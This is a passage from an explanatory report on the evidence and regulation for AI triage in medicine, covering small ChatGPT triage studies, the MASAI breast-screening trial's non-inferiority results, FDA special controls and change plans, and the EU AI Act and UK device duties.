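Most research on AI triage uses hospital data. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 22 studies, 19 of which used real patient data from emergency departments or hospitals. The other three covered general practice using written cases or interviews. Controlled evaluations typically report AUCs between 0.82 and 0.94 and sensitivities that often exceed 75%. However, most are retrospective, and few report results by age, ethnicity or language, or check performance after deployment.

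A sensitivity of 75% means missing one emergency in four, so these results fall far short of supporting a claim of "fewer than 1%". An AUC describes how well the scores rank patients across all thresholds, but the hospital uses only one or two, so the AUC does not bound the miss rate.

Some studies are also too small to support strong claims. *Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage*, a review, describes a study that tested ChatGPT on 30 clinical cases and found it unreliable at applying the Manchester Triage System, a widely used urgency scale. Another study used 50 scenarios and found that ChatGPT identified the most urgent patients well but did poorly across the full scale. Even if the 30 cases had been a random sample and ChatGPT had made no errors, they would show only that its error rate was below about 10% at 95% confidence.

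Prospective evidence is scarcer. In 2025, Andrew Taylor and colleagues published a study comparing several US emergency departments before and after triage nurses began receiving recommendations from an AI tool. This design measures how a department performs with the tool, including the nurses' decisions to override it, so it cannot isolate the AI's error rate. Other changes during the same period, such as new staff or a milder flu season, could also account for part of any difference.

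### A randomized trial in breast screening

Randomization removes the problem of other changes over time, because both groups of patients attend the same clinics in the same period. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, one radiologist read the examinations that the software scored 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

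The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a scan that seemed normal. The screening missed some of these cancers, and others grew afterwards. Counting them avoids much of the problem of hidden misses, because doctors usually diagnose a cancer once it causes symptoms, whatever the AI's output was. However, it requires following each woman for two years.

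The trial tested non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin was 20%, so the AI group's rate of interval cancers could be at most 1.2 times that of the other group. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results:

| | AI support | Two radiologists |
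|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.2, so the trial met its target. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports the observed difference as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 instead of 93. But the confidence interval also includes an increase of up to 18%, so the trial does not establish that AI support lowers the rate.

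The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mainly from finding more cancers at screening. The published figures imply about 338 such cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. With 93 interval cancers in each group, sensitivity in the AI group would still have been 78%. Early treatment of some of the additional cancers may have helped patients, while others might never have caused symptoms, but both kinds raise sensitivity equally.

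The trial compared two ways of organizing screening. It does not bound the error rate of the software alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The result also depends on the radiologists' skill, the women who attended, the rule for assigning a second reader and the software version, which was 1.7, the older of the two compared above. In a country where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, the trial would have needed a different control group. The result does not apply to a hospital that lets AI send emergency patients home.

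### United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device. Its rules for software that prioritizes medical images include "special controls", requirements that every product of this type must meet. The developer must test the software under a protocol fixed in advance and show that it provides effective triage. The test set must contain enough cases from important groups of patients and types of scanner to calculate confidence intervals for each. The labelling must summarize the test methods and results.

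The special controls set no maximum error rate, but the FDA can still judge a particular product against a numerical goal. It created this category in 2018 for Viz.AI's software, which alerts specialists to possible blocked arteries in the brain. In the supporting test, the software's sensitivity was about 88%, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was just above the 80% goal.

A miss rate of 12% is tolerable there because the software is only allowed to speed up a review. Under the FDA's definition of the category, the software does not remove cases from the reading queue, and standard care remains the default for every patient. If it misses a stroke, the scan waits as long as it would have without the software. The imaginary hospital's classifier would not fit this category, because it reads a nurse's record and clears patients.

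A 2022 law also lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the product. In guidance finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks the company to describe the planned changes, the data and methods for retraining and testing each new version, the criteria each version must meet, and the risks. If a new version follows the plan, the company can release it without a new application. This approach is practical because a test of one version guarantees nothing about the next. The criteria are numerical but specific to the product, and the guidance does not prescribe a confidence level such as 95% for every update. A plan can also include monitoring after release.

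### European Union

The EU's AI Act lists systems for triaging emergency patients among its high-risk uses. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy is measured. Under Article 9, the provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. The Act doesn't set those thresholds, so a provider could comply while using a different limit on missed emergencies than a hospital would choose.

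The declared figure does not have to be a bound with a confidence level. If it is overall accuracy, it can be high even when the system misses a large share of emergencies. Other articles require the provider to collect and analyse performance data after the sale and to report serious incidents. They also require the hospital to monitor the system in use.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reported that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The law postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as many medical devices. EU law on medical devices already applies.

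### United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI law of this kind. Triage software that counts as a medical device must meet the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which require it to perform as its manufacturer intends but set no common error rate. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents. NHS safety standards require both the supplier and the organization using the software to record hazards and explain why the remaining risks are acceptable.

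These duties allow large gaps in the evidence. Alamoudi and colleagues found no study of AI triage that used real patient data from general practice. They call for trials in ordinary practices, results for separate groups of patients, and continued checks for errors. Meanwhile, monthly online consultation requests in England, not all of which go through AI systems, rose from about 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million two years later. The process for breast screening is more demanding. In 2025 the government announced a trial of AI with nearly 700,000 women before any decision on national use.

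| Rules | Fixed numerical error limit? | Disclosed measurement? | Monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA controls for image triage | No, though the FDA may apply a goal to a product | Yes, in the labelling | Not in the special controls, but general incident reporting applies |
| FDA policy on planned changes | No, the approved plan sets criteria for each product | Each new version needs testing under the plan | Can be part of the plan |
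| EU AI Act, from December 2027 for listed uses | No, the provider sets thresholds | Yes, in the instructions for use | Yes, by provider and hospital |
| UK device rules and NHS standards | No | Evidence of performance and safety, with no single required metric | Yes, by the manufacturer, with continuing risk management by the user |
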